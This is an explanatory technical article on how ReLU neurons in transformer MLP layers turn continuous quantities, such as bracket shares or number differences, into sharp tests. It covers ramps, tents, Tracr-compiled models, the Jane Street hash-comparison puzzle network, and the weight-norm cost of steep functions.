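# How transformer MLP neurons compute sharp functions of continuous quantities

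## Continuous quantities inside a transformer, and what one ReLU neuron does to them

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes a long list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Transformers underlie the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of what these lists encode is continuous, such as the size of a number in the text or the fraction of brackets so far that are opening ones. But the task often calls for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether two numbers are equal or whether a string of brackets balances, so the network has to turn a continuous quantity into a sharp distinction. The natural place for this is the network's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which consist of many simple units called neurons. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal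 computations, studies how these layers do it.

### The residual stream

A tokenizer cuts the input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in small experimental networks, single characters such as brackets. The network then assigns each token a vector, which had 512 entries in the original transformer (Vaswani et al., 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). Each attention and MLP layer adds its output to this vector, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream.

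Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from it by taking a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding a vector. You could therefore rotate the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, without changing the network's behaviour, so the 512 individual entries have no special status.

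A quantity can therefore lie along a direction in the stream rather than in a single entry. If u is a fixed vector of length one, the stream can contain p·u plus other material, and as long as that material is perpendicular to u, the dot product of u with the stream is p. A quantity held in this way is a continuous feature. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts in general as directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Everything below assumes only the weak version, that the one quantity at issue has a direction.

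### How attention produces a share

Attention layers move information between positions. For position i, the layer computes a weight α_ij for each position j, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs

c_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where v_j is a linear function of the stream at position j. In most language models a mask restricts the sum to position i and those before it. The output is a weighted average, and an average of all-or-nothing items is a matter of degree.

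Take the string "(()(" with one token per bracket. Suppose v_j is u for an opening bracket and zero for a closing one, and the last position spreads its attention evenly. Each bracket gets a weight of 1/4, so the output is (u + u + 0 + u)/4 = 0.75u. The coefficient of u is the share of opening brackets in the string. If the earlier positions also spread their attention evenly over the tokens the causal mask lets them see, the four positions hold the shares for the four prefixes: 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75.

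Attention is easy to make even. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, does it by setting to zero the two matrices that determine the weights, so that all positions score the same. It also explains why a count C usually appears inside a transformer as the share C/n, where n is the length of the input. A count grows with the length of the input, while theorems cited in the paper show that the values inside a transformer stay bounded under fairly mild conditions. Using a share loses nothing for checking balance, since equal numbers of the two brackets mean a share of exactly one half. But the distinctions become finer as the text gets longer, because a single bracket shifts the share by only 1/n.

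Trained networks produce features of this kind too. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies 36 small transformers trained on the paths of walkers on a grid. The feature of interest was the walker's coordinates divided by the number of steps, which is an average over the steps taken. A linear function fitted to the residual stream recovered these values well just after the attention layer and less well after the MLP layer, which the paper attributes to the MLP's nonlinear transformation. The bracket example suggests the same division of labour between attention and MLP. This is evidence that the stream contains these values, but the network may not use them to produce its answers.

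### One neuron

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It computes

y = W_out ReLU(W_in x + b)

from the stream x and adds y back to the stream (many versions also add a second bias after W_out). ReLU, for "rectified linear unit", returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron. The original transformer had 2,048 of them per layer for its 512-entry stream, and Elhage and colleagues give four neurons per dimension as typical.

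It helps to take the formula apart neuron by neuron, as Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) do in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*:

y = Σ_k ReLU(w_k · x + b_k) o_k

Neuron k projects the residual stream onto a direction w_k, adds a bias b_k, applies the ReLU, and uses the result to scale a fixed output vector o_k. Naganna and colleagues omit the biases, but we need them here because b_k sets the projection value at which neuron k turns on.

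The ReLU's input, w_k · x + b_k, is called the pre-activation. Suppose the stream x is p·u plus other terms, where w_k · u = 4, w_k is perpendicular to the other terms, and b_k = −2. The pre-activation is then 4p − 2.

| Share p | Pre-activation 4p − 2 | ReLU(4p − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The output of ReLU(4p − 2) is zero up to p = 0.5, then rises linearly with a slope of 4. The corner at 0.5, called the kink, is where the pre-activation crosses zero. Its position is minus the bias divided by the weight, so a bias of −3 would move it to 0.75. Doubling both the weight and the bias doubles the slope without moving the kink. Flipping both signs gives ReLU(2 − 4p), which is positive below 0.5 and zero above it.

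The assumption that w is perpendicular to everything else in the stream is optimistic. If the other material contributes 0.2 to the pre-activation on some input, the kink for that input moves from 0.5 to 0.45. This shift hardly matters for a rough test of "more or less than half", but it can make an exact test give the wrong answer.

### Logits, and what a straight line cannot do

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible output. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for inspecting transformers, applies the same matrix to the stream at intermediate layers to see which outputs score highest there. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two outputs, say "balanced" and "unbalanced", the probabilities depend only on z, the first logit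 minus the second, and the first output has probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

Without the ReLU, the MLP layer computes W_out(W_in x + b), which is a linear map plus a constant. Stacking several such layers gives another map of the same form. If only p varies, every logit difference such a network can produce is a straight line in p, z = ap + c.

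A linear function is enough to answer some yes-or-no questions. To test whether p is above 0.5, a readout can check the sign of 4p − 2, with no neuron involved. Yang and colleagues note that theoretical papers very commonly read a transformer's output this way. Checking the sign works only at the final output, however. If a later layer has to combine the answer with the result of another test, it needs a 1 or a 0, but it receives 4p − 2, which is large for some inputs and tiny for others.

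A straight line cannot give the right scores for the question "Is p exactly 0.5?" The score for "yes" would have to be higher at 0.5 than at either 0.25 or 0.75, but a line's value at 0.5 is the average of its values at those two points, so it cannot exceed both. Softmax doesn't help because it always rises with z, so it can bend a line into an S-shaped curve but not into a peak.

One ReLU is enough to produce a peak at p = 0.5, because the MLP layer adds its output to a stream that still carries the linear function of p. The combination 4p − 2·ReLU(4p − 2) takes the values 1, 2 and 1 at p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. (The absolute value function can also be built from a linear term and a ReLU.) A cutoff of 1.5 correctly identifies "balanced" strings of four brackets. But in a string of 40 brackets with 21 open, p is 0.525 and the combination is 1.9, so the same cutoff wrongly classifies the string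 as balanced.

### LayerNorm and smoother neurons

Two features of real transformers complicate this arithmetic. The first is LayerNorm (layer normalisation). At each position, it subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues placed it after each layer's addition to the stream. In the designs that Elhage and colleagues analyse, it comes at the start of each layer, so the layer receives a rescaled copy of the stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that, in practice, LayerNorm constrains the length of the vector.

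Most of LayerNorm can be folded into the neighbouring weights, as both Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues do. This leaves one scaling factor, s, which differs from input to input. The example neuron's pre-activation is then 4sp − 2, so its kink is at p = 0.5/s. On an input where s is 0.8, the kink moves to 0.625.

Encoding opening brackets as +u and closing brackets as −u avoids the problem. Uniform attention then produces (2p − 1)u, which is 0.5u for "(()(" and zero for any balanced string. Rescaling zero gives zero, so a neuron with no bias keeps its kink at p = 0.5 for any s, and only the slope beyond the kink varies. This works only for a threshold at the zero point of the encoding, so it would not help a test for p = 0.7.

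(Strictly speaking, dividing by the standard deviation is itself a nonlinear operation, and Yang and colleagues use LayerNorm to amplify signals. The argument about straight lines holds for a fixed s.)

The second complication is that many language models do not use ReLU. BERT and the GPT models use GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For pre-activations of −1, 0 and 1, GELU returns about −0.16, 0 and 0.84, while ReLU returns 0, 0 and 1. GELU has a smooth bend where ReLU has a corner, and it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The two functions nearly coincide far from the bend, so a GELU neuron with large weights behaves much like a ReLU neuron outside a narrow range of inputs. Conclusions about kinks therefore apply to it approximately.

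Gated units differ more from ReLU. In SwiGLU, which Barez and colleagues mention is used in Llama 3, each unit takes two projections of the stream, passes one through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by the other. If both projections depend on p, the output can contain a term close to p², which no single ReLU neuron produces. ReLU is still the usual choice for working out what neurons can compute, because its behaviour is exact and easy to follow by hand.

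### Continuous curves and a task that jumps

If LayerNorm's scaling factor is held fixed, a ReLU layer that reads a single quantity p computes a continuous, piecewise-linear function of p, with at most one kink per neuron. Yang and colleagues show that, conversely, a layer with enough neurons can exactly reproduce any continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces. But no number of neurons can exactly compute "greater than" or "equal to", because these functions jump between 0 and 1, and a sum of continuous functions is continuous.

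A continuous function can replace a step here because the inputs do not fill the whole line. In a string of four brackets, p can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a curve with the right values at those five points gives the correct answer for every string, whatever its values in between. The curve can rise steeply in the gap where the step would be. A handful of neurons can be constructed to produce such a rise, but whether training leads a network to anything similar is a harder question that has to be tested empirically.

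## Building steps, absolute values and equality tests from ReLU neurons

Two ReLU neurons are enough to build a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 in the gap between two possible inputs. Let x be the quantity, t the threshold and δ the width of the climb. The ramp is

R(x) = [ReLU(x − t + δ) − ReLU(x − t)]/δ

Below t − δ both neurons are off, so R is 0. Between t − δ and t only the first neuron is on, and R rises with slope 1/δ. Above t both are on and their slopes cancel, so R stays at δ/δ = 1.

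To test whether more than half of four brackets are open, R has to be 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0.75. This gives t = 0.75 and δ = 0.25, so R(p) = 4[ReLU(p − 0.5) − ReLU(p − 0.75)].

| Share p | ReLU(p − 0.5) | ReLU(p − 0.75) | R(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

In an MLP layer, both neurons would project the residual stream onto u, with biases of −0.5 and −0.75. Both would write along the direction o, the first with weight 4 and the second with weight −4. A later layer would then read a clean 1 or 0 along o.

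The ramp can be narrower than the gap. If it climbs between 0.6 and 0.65, other material in the stream can shift p by up to 0.1 in either direction without changing the answer. But the slope is then 20 rather than 4, and steeper ramps need larger weights.

### Absolute values

The absolute value |x| is the distance of x from zero. As Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out, two ReLU neurons compute it exactly:

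|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 3 the two terms are 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they are 0 and 3. Unlike the ramp, this is not a stand-in for anything. It is correct for every x, with no gap or margin required. (Olah uses it as a known answer against which to test an interpretability tool.)

One neuron is enough when the readout also has access to x, which it does in a transformer because the residual stream still carries x past the MLP layer:

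|x| = 2ReLU(x) − x

A transformer can use this in two ways. The neuron can write 2ReLU(x) along a new direction, and a later layer can subtract x from it. Alternatively, the neuron can compute ReLU(−x) and write twice the result back along u, the direction that already holds x. For x = −3 the stream then holds −3 + 6 = 3, and for x = 3 it still holds 3. This saves a direction but destroys the sign of x, so it is only suitable when no later computation uses the sign.

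The one-neuron peak for balanced brackets, 4p − 2ReLU(4p − 2), equals 2 − |4p − 2|, an upside-down absolute value. It falls linearly on both sides of p = 0.5, so shares close to 0.5 score almost as high as 0.5 itself.

### Tents and intervals

A test for one exact value v needs a curve that goes up and comes down again. Take a ramp that reaches 1 at v and subtract a second ramp that starts to climb at v and reaches 1 at v + δ. Each ramp has two neurons, but the first ramp ends where the second begins, so both contain the term ReLU(x − v) and one neuron with twice the weight can supply it. The result is the tent:

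T(x) = [ReLU(x − v + δ) − 2ReLU(x − v) + ReLU(x − v − δ)]/δ

T is 0 up to v − δ, rises to 1 at v, falls back to 0 at v + δ and stays there. Beyond v + δ all three neurons are on, but their slopes cancel (1 − 2 + 1 = 0), and so do their constant terms.

In a string of 40 brackets, each extra open bracket raises the share of open brackets by 0.025. With v = 0.5 and δ = 0.025, the tent outputs 1 for a string with 20 open brackets and 0 for a string with 21. With the old width of 0.25, it would output 0.9 for the second string.

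If the two ramps do not touch, the result is a test for an interval. The function

[ReLU(x − l + δ) − ReLU(x − l) − ReLU(x − h) + ReLU(x − h − δ)]/δ

is 1 from l to h and 0 below l − δ and above h + δ. It takes four neurons. For whole numbers δ can be 1, so the test for "between 10 and 19" is ReLU(x − 9) − ReLU(x − 10) − ReLU(x − 19) + ReLU(x − 20). At x = 15 this is 6 − 5 = 1, and at x = 25 it is 16 − 15 − 6 + 5 = 0.

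An interval test is also useful for detecting a single value. Suppose x is a whole number but reaches the neurons with an error of up to 0.25. A tent at zero then gives between 0.75 and 1 when the true value is 0, and up to 0.25 when it is 1. An interval test that is 1 from −0.25 to 0.25 and 0 beyond ±0.75 gives exactly 1 in the first case and exactly 0 in the second. Its fourth neuron makes the top flat, so an error of this size around 0 doesn't change the output.

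### Why these counts are minimal

Any function of x that one ReLU layer and a linear readout can produce has the form

f(x) = αx + c + Σ_k o_k ReLU(w_k x + b_k)

where αx comes from the residual stream, c is a constant, and o_k is now a single number, the amount neuron k contributes to the readout. The term for neuron k is a straight line on either side of its kink at −b_k/w_k. Passing the kink from left to right changes the slope of f by |w_k|o_k. (If w_k is positive, the neuron switches on and adds a slope of w_k o_k. If w_k is negative, it switches off and takes that slope away.) So each neuron adds at most one kink, and the sign of o_k fixes whether f bends upwards or downwards there. The terms αx and c add no kinks at all.

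The ramp has two kinks, the tent three and the interval test four, so a single layer needs at least two, three and four neurons respectively to build them. The absolute value has one kink and needs only one neuron if αx is available. Without αx it needs two, because a single neuron plus a constant is flat on one side of its kink, while |x| slopes on both sides.

| Function | Kinks | Neurons if the readout includes x | Neurons if it does not |
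|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ramp | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interval | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the inputs are whole numbers, an equality test needs as many kinks as the tent has, even though it only has to be right at those inputs. Suppose f has to be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. Its average slope between successive points is 0, then 1, then −1, then 0. So f has to bend upwards somewhere between −2 and 0, downwards somewhere between −1 and 1, and upwards again somewhere between 0 and 2. Each neuron bends f in one place and in one direction, so this takes three neurons. Fewer neurons are enough only if the inputs are more limited. For example, if x can only be −1, 0 or 1, then 1 − |x| is a perfect test and takes one neuron.

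By the same formula, the slope of f never exceeds L = |α| + Σ_k |w_k o_k|, so f needs a distance of at least 1/L to rise from 0 to 1. It therefore can't make a true jump with finite weights. But if every input is either v or at least δ away from v, the tent is 1 at v and 0 at the other inputs, so it matches the indicator function exactly on every input.

### Testing whether two numbers are equal

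Testing whether two numbers a and b are equal amounts to testing whether their difference d = a − b is zero. Suppose an attention layer has brought both numbers to the same position, with a along one direction of the residual stream and b along another. A neuron with weight 1 on the first direction and −1 on the second has pre-activation a − b plus its bias, so the subtraction needs no neurons of its own.

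For whole numbers, a tent at zero with δ = 1 gives

T(d) = ReLU(d + 1) − 2ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − 1)

| a, b | d | ReLU(d + 1) | ReLU(d) | ReLU(d − 1) | T(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 46 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 47, 46 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 46 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The same three neurons work for every pair of whole numbers, however large, as long as the arithmetic is exact. Using a and b separately, instead of only their difference d = a − b, would not reduce the number of neurons needed. If b stays fixed at 46, the output is a function of a alone that must be 1 at 46 and 0 at 44, 45, 47 and 48, and by the argument above this requires three kinks. Testing whether a is greater than b takes only two neurons, because the ramp ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1) is 0 when a ≤ b and 1 when a > b.

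If the network only has to announce the answer, it can manage with less. The "equal" logit minus the "not equal" logit only has to be clearly positive when d = 0 and clearly negative otherwise. An absolute value can do that:

z = k(1/2 − |d|)

The 1/2 puts the dividing line midway between |d| = 0 and |d| = 1, and k sets how confident the answers are. With k = 10 and the one-neuron expression for |d|, the formula becomes z = 5 + 10d − 20ReLU(d).

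| a, b | z = 10(1/2 − \|d\|) | Probability of "equal" | 10(T(d) − 1/2) | Probability of "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 46 | 5 | 0.993 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 47, 46 | −5 | 0.007 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 50, 46 | −35 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −5 | 0.007 |

The last two columns use the tent as the score instead. Both versions give the right answers and are equally confident about the hardest cases, so the tent's two extra neurons don't help a classifier. On easy cases, the absolute-value version becomes more confident as the numbers move apart, whereas the tent gives every unequal pair the same score. This difference can identify the design from the outputs alone, at least if nothing else in the network adds to the logits.

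The difference matters more when the answer is an intermediate result. A later layer can count how many of several pairs are equal by adding up their tents. If it added up the scores z instead, one pair with d = 4, which scores −35, would cancel out seven equal pairs, which score 5 each.

### What a second MLP layer adds

Once an early layer has produced clean 0s and 1s, one neuron in a later layer can combine them. In a post on how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gives the basic example, logical AND. If f and g are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(f + g − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, because f + g − 1 is −1, 0 or 1 and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. Since the residual stream also carries f and g, a single neuron is enough for OR, which is f + g − ReLU(f + g − 1), and for "exactly one of the two", which is f + g − 2ReLU(f + g − 1). NOT is 1 − f and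 needs no neuron.

A linear function F of two flags cannot compute AND, because F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0) is always 0 for a linear function but 1 for AND (and −1 for OR). The Google DeepMind team used an averaged version of this quantity to measure how far individual neurons in a pretrained model compute ANDs. The results were evidence against the simple idea that single neurons look up facts in one step by computing ANDs.

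The AND of n flags is ReLU(f₁ + … + fₙ − (n − 1)). Each flag must be very close to 0 or 1, because the errors add up. If 16 flags should all be 1 but each is 0.95, their sum is 15.2 and the AND returns 0.2 instead of 1. Passing each flag through another ramp before the AND can correct this. For example, 2[ReLU(y − 0.25) − ReLU(y − 0.75)] maps every value below 0.25 to 0 and every value above 0.75 to 1.

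A second layer also gets around the count of three neurons for a tent. Compute |d| with one neuron in the first layer, then let one neuron in the second layer compute

ReLU(1 − |d|/δ)

This is 1 at d = 0, falls to 0 at a distance of δ, and stays at 0 because the ReLU removes the negative part. It is the same tent, built with two neurons. The counting argument still holds for each layer, but the second neuron's pre-activation is already bent, so it can cross zero twice and create two kinks instead of one. The drawback is that the result is available one layer later.

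The same method can test whether two lists of whole numbers are equal. If d₁ to dₙ are the differences between corresponding entries, ReLU(1 − |d₁| − … − |dₙ|) is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 otherwise, since a single mismatch brings the sum inside the ReLU to zero or below.

### A network that compares numbers with tents

These formulas appear in a working network that the trading firm Jane Street published as a puzzle. It released all the weights and left readers to work out what the network did. The network output zero for almost every input. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows a student called Alex as he solves the puzzle. He noticed immediately that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant that somebody had designed the network instead of training it.

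The network is a plain stack of linear layers and ReLUs, without attention or a residual stream. Most of it computes MD5, a hash function that is easy to run but very hard to reverse. MD5 turns a text into 16 bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The last two layers compare these 16 numbers with a fixed target.

The comparison is the tent with δ = 1. For each hash byte h and its target t, the second-to-last layer has three neurons, which compute ReLU(h − t − 1), ReLU(h − t) and ReLU(h − t + 1), with the target stored in their biases. The last layer weights these by 1, −2 and 1, which gives 1 if the byte matches and 0 if it does not, then adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15. A final ReLU would turn this into an AND of the 16 match flags. The sum needs no separate layer because reading out a tent and adding up flags are both linear. In total, 48 neurons and one output unit test whether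 two 16-byte numbers are equal.

*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's account, confirms the layer sizes and the pattern of weights. Its author checked the three-neuron formula in code for every target from 1 to 254 and every possible byte, and it returned 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. The three groups of neurons supply the three kinks of the tent, which needs all of them, so the account is wrong to describe them as redundant copies of the target that make the network more robust. The sum before any final ReLU is the number of matching bytes minus 15, so a wrong input with one matching byte gives −14, not −15 or less as the account claims. If hash bytes behave like random numbers, about 6% of wrong inputs match in at least one place.

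The design uses more neurons than necessary. Without a residual path, an absolute value takes two neurons, so the formula ReLU(1 − |d₁| − … − |d₁₆|) would have needed 32 neurons in place of Jane Street's 48.

Alex also found an unintended bug: the network computes MD5 incorrectly for inputs longer than 32 characters. One of its early circuits should store the length of the input, in bits, as four bytes. A length of 384 should become 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stores 384, 0, 0, 0. A later step converts the first of these numbers into eight binary digits, which works only for numbers up to 255. From 384 it produces seven 1s and a lowest "digit" of 130. Constructions of this kind are exact on the inputs they were designed for, but can return values other than 0 and 1 outside that range.

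Jane Street wanted to stop solvers from starting at a nonzero output and working back to the input with gradients, which measure how the output changes when an earlier value changes slightly. Tents help because they are flat more than δ away from the target, so you can't tell from the gradient there whether h is too high or too low. Training uses these same gradients to adjust a network's earlier layers. An absolute value has a slope everywhere except at its kink, so its gradient does show which way to move h. This is a reason to expect absolute values to be easier to learn than ready-made tents, but it is only an argument. The puzzle network's weights were set by hand, so it shows that the circuit works but not whether training would find it.

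### Compiling programs into transformers

Jane Street's network does one job and is not a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general method, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match what transformers can do. The compiler turns an operation on each position separately into an MLP layer, and an operation that selects positions and averages over them into an attention layer.

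Their main example, which is similar to the bracket example, is a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" at each position. An MLP layer first writes a 1 at every "x" and a 0 elsewhere, and an attention layer then averages these values over the tokens so far. For the input "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Two hold the 0/1 values and the fractions, and the rest hold the input.

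The MLP layers in Tracr have no biases, which neurons normally use to move their kinks away from zero. Lindner and colleagues instead reserve one dimension of the residual stream that is 1 at every position. A neuron with a weight of 4 on p and −2 on this constant dimension has the pre-activation 4p − 2, just as if it had a bias of −2.

Tracr leaves out LayerNorm, but in a model that has it, a constant direction would keep the kink in place. With an ordinary bias, LayerNorm's scaling factor s shifts the kink. A constant direction is part of the residual stream, so it scales with everything else. The pre-activation becomes s(4p − 2), and the kink stays at 0.5. The slope still changes with s, so the height of a ramp or a tent built this way would also vary.

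To compute a function of a numerical variable, Lindner and colleagues' compiler first works out which values the variable can take. There are finitely many because the vocabulary and input length are limited. The compiler then builds an MLP layer in two halves. The half before the ReLU sorts the variable's value into buckets around the known values, and the half after it gives each bucket its own output.

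You can picture the result as a staircase of ramps. If the possible values are v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ, put a ramp R_i in the gap just below v_i and compute

f(v₁) + Σ_{i≥2} [f(v_i) − f(v_{i−1})] R_i(x)

Each ramp that x has passed adds the next change in f, so the total at v_i is f(v_i). This takes 2(n − 1) neurons, or fewer if some of the changes are zero. For the equality test, f changes only as d reaches 0 and as it leaves 0, so two ramps remain, which form the four-neuron interval test.

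One of Tracr's standard components applies this rule to count the tokens that satisfy a condition. An attention layer spreads its weight evenly over those tokens and a special token at the start of the sequence. If w tokens satisfy the condition, the special token receives the weight x = 1/(1 + w). An MLP layer then has to recover w = 1/x − 1, which is a curve. But if w can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, then x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, and a staircase with three ramps, or six neurons, gives the exact count. Straight lines between the four points would also work and would take only two neurons plus a linear term, but with the staircase, a small error in x leaves the count unchanged. The gaps between the values of x shrink quickly as w grows, however. 1/3 and 1/4 are 1/12 apart, while 1/10 and 1/11 are only 1/110 apart.

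Tracr can also store a number as a category, with a separate dimension for each possible value. A function of two such variables then becomes a lookup table, and the first half of the MLP layer encodes every pair of values. For two numbers from 0 to 99, that is 10,000 pairs. The tent on a − b needs only three neurons, because a weight vector can compute a − b when the numbers are encoded continuously.

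Lindner and colleagues say that a network could in principle learn their compiled weights, but they warn that results on compiled models may not carry over to real ones. For example, compiled models keep every variable in its own perpendicular subspace, while trained models probably reuse dimensions. In one experiment that hints at the effect of training, they trained a single matrix to squeeze a compiled model's residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The training objective rewarded correct outputs and penalised any departure from the original model's values at each layer.

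For the program that computes fractions of "x", the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. A program that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same values. Their average cosine similarity to the original outputs stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The compiled model had stored each token's target position as a category, whereas the compressed model appeared to store it as a single number along one direction. Gradient descent had changed the encoding even though it could adjust only one matrix and the objective discouraged the change. A network that learns all its weights from scratch has much more room to depart from the designs above.

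## What sharpness costs

A tent for strings of 40 brackets needs slopes of 40 on both sides of p = 0.5. A person can set these slopes by hand, but a trained network has to reach them by gradual adjustment, and ordinary training methods tend to keep weights and slopes small.

### The smallest weights that produce a given curve

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out how large the weights of a ReLU network must be to compute a given function f of one variable. Their network has a single hidden layer and no limit on the number of neurons. They measure the size of the weights by half the sum of their squares,

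C = ½ Σ_k (w_k² + o_k²)

where w_k is the input weight of neuron k and o_k its output weight. The biases do not count. The theorem gives the smallest C with which such networks can match f, either exactly or ever more closely as neurons are added:

R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change in slope. If f is piecewise linear, this is the sum of the absolute slope changes at the kinks. The second term adds the slopes at the far left and far right, and it only matters for functions with a strong overall tilt. For example, f(x) = x has no kinks but has a cost of 2, because the network has to build it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). In a transformer, the residual stream carries x past the MLP layer anyway. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to several inputs. It adds a linear path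 of this kind and leaves the path's weights out of the cost.

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weight w and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight o by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Under this rescaling, the weight penalty ½(w² + o²) is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and it then equals |wo|. Since |wo| is also the size of the slope change at the neuron's kink, the total penalty over all neurons is at least the sum of the sizes of their slope changes.

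| Function | Slopes from left to right | Cost | Cost for δ = 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | −1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ramp | 0, 1/δ, 0 | 2/δ | 80 |
| Tent | 0, 1/δ, −1/δ, 0 | 4/δ | 160 |
| Interval | 0, 1/δ, 0, −1/δ, 0 | 4/δ | 160 |

The cost doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so at the same δ the interval test has the same cost as the tent, despite its extra neuron. But its flat top takes up part of the margin. For whole numbers with errors of up to 0.25, δ has to shrink from 1 to 0.5, which raises the cost from 4 to 8.

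Savarese and colleagues also prove that no exact fit has a smaller weight norm than the one that joins the data points with straight lines. A string of 40 brackets has 41 possible shares. If the target is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at the other 40 shares, joining the points gives the tent, so no curve with those values has a weight norm below 160.

A classifier can work with less total slope change. Suppose the logit difference has to be 5 at p = 0.5 and −5 at the nearest misses, which are 1/40 away on each side. It then has to rise by 10 and fall by 10 over those distances, which requires slopes of 400 and −400 and a total slope change of at least 800. The upside-down absolute value 5 − 400|p − 0.5| has a total of exactly 800, while a tent stretched to the same two values has 1,600.

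### Weight decay

Weight decay, a common training setting, penalises large weights. In its simplest form it adds λC to the loss, where λ is a small constant. By the theorem, the best one-layer network under this penalty is the one whose function f minimises the loss plus λR(f). A steeper function is therefore better only if it lowers the loss by more than it raises λR(f).

It often does, because the penalty lowers confidence only slowly as δ shrinks. Suppose the logit difference is m on balanced strings and −m on near misses. The loss on these strings shrinks roughly like e^(−m), while the absolute-value score is 4m/δ. If the mix of strings stays the same, halving δ lowers the best m by ln 2, or about 0.7. A network that gave near misses a 0.7% chance of being balanced would then give them about 1.3%.

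Some training setups also penalise the biases. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) shows that this multiplies the penalty on a slope change at position x by √(1 + x²), and that the exact fit with the smallest penalty becomes unique and has few kinks. Kinks far from zero are therefore penalised more, so with δ = 1, a tent that tests whether a is 46 has a penalty of about 184, compared with 4.8 for a tent at zero that tests whether a − b is 0.

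These figures hold for one layer that reads p at a fixed scale, but other layers in a transformer can also contribute to the slope. If a slope of 160 comes from multiplying two weights, the weight penalty is at least 160. With three weights in the chain, the minimum is about 44. An attention layer that writes p with a larger coefficient therefore reduces the penalty for a steep function of p. Savarese and colleagues find the matching rule for a simplified deep architecture, where the penalty grows with the 2/L power of the slope for L layers of weights.

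Depth matters even more with several inputs. Ongie and colleagues show that a round bump of radius ε and fixed height requires a sum of squared weights proportional to 1/ε, much like the tent. But in two or more dimensions, a single hidden layer generally needs an infinite sum of squared weights to represent a piecewise-linear function that is zero outside a bounded region. The test for two matching pairs, ReLU(1 − |d₁| − |d₂|), is such a function, but it needs only small weights with two hidden layers.

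### Slopes and gradient descent

Without any weight decay, the learning rate can limit slopes too. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η overshoots in steep valleys of the loss, so it can settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η. For one-input, one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that fit their data exactly under squared loss, Mulayoff and colleagues showed in 2021 that this implies

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

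where g is a weighting that is large in the middle of the data and small at the edges. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, extended the bound to noisy data, with extra terms for the noise and the remaining error. In their simulations, larger learning rates led to functions with fewer kinks.

If the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, g is about 0.06 near p = 0.5. The 40-bracket tent then contributes roughly 10 to the left side, so the learning rate has to stay below about 0.1. For 400 brackets the limit is about 0.01. Transformers usually train with different optimisers and a different loss, so these exact limits do not apply to them.

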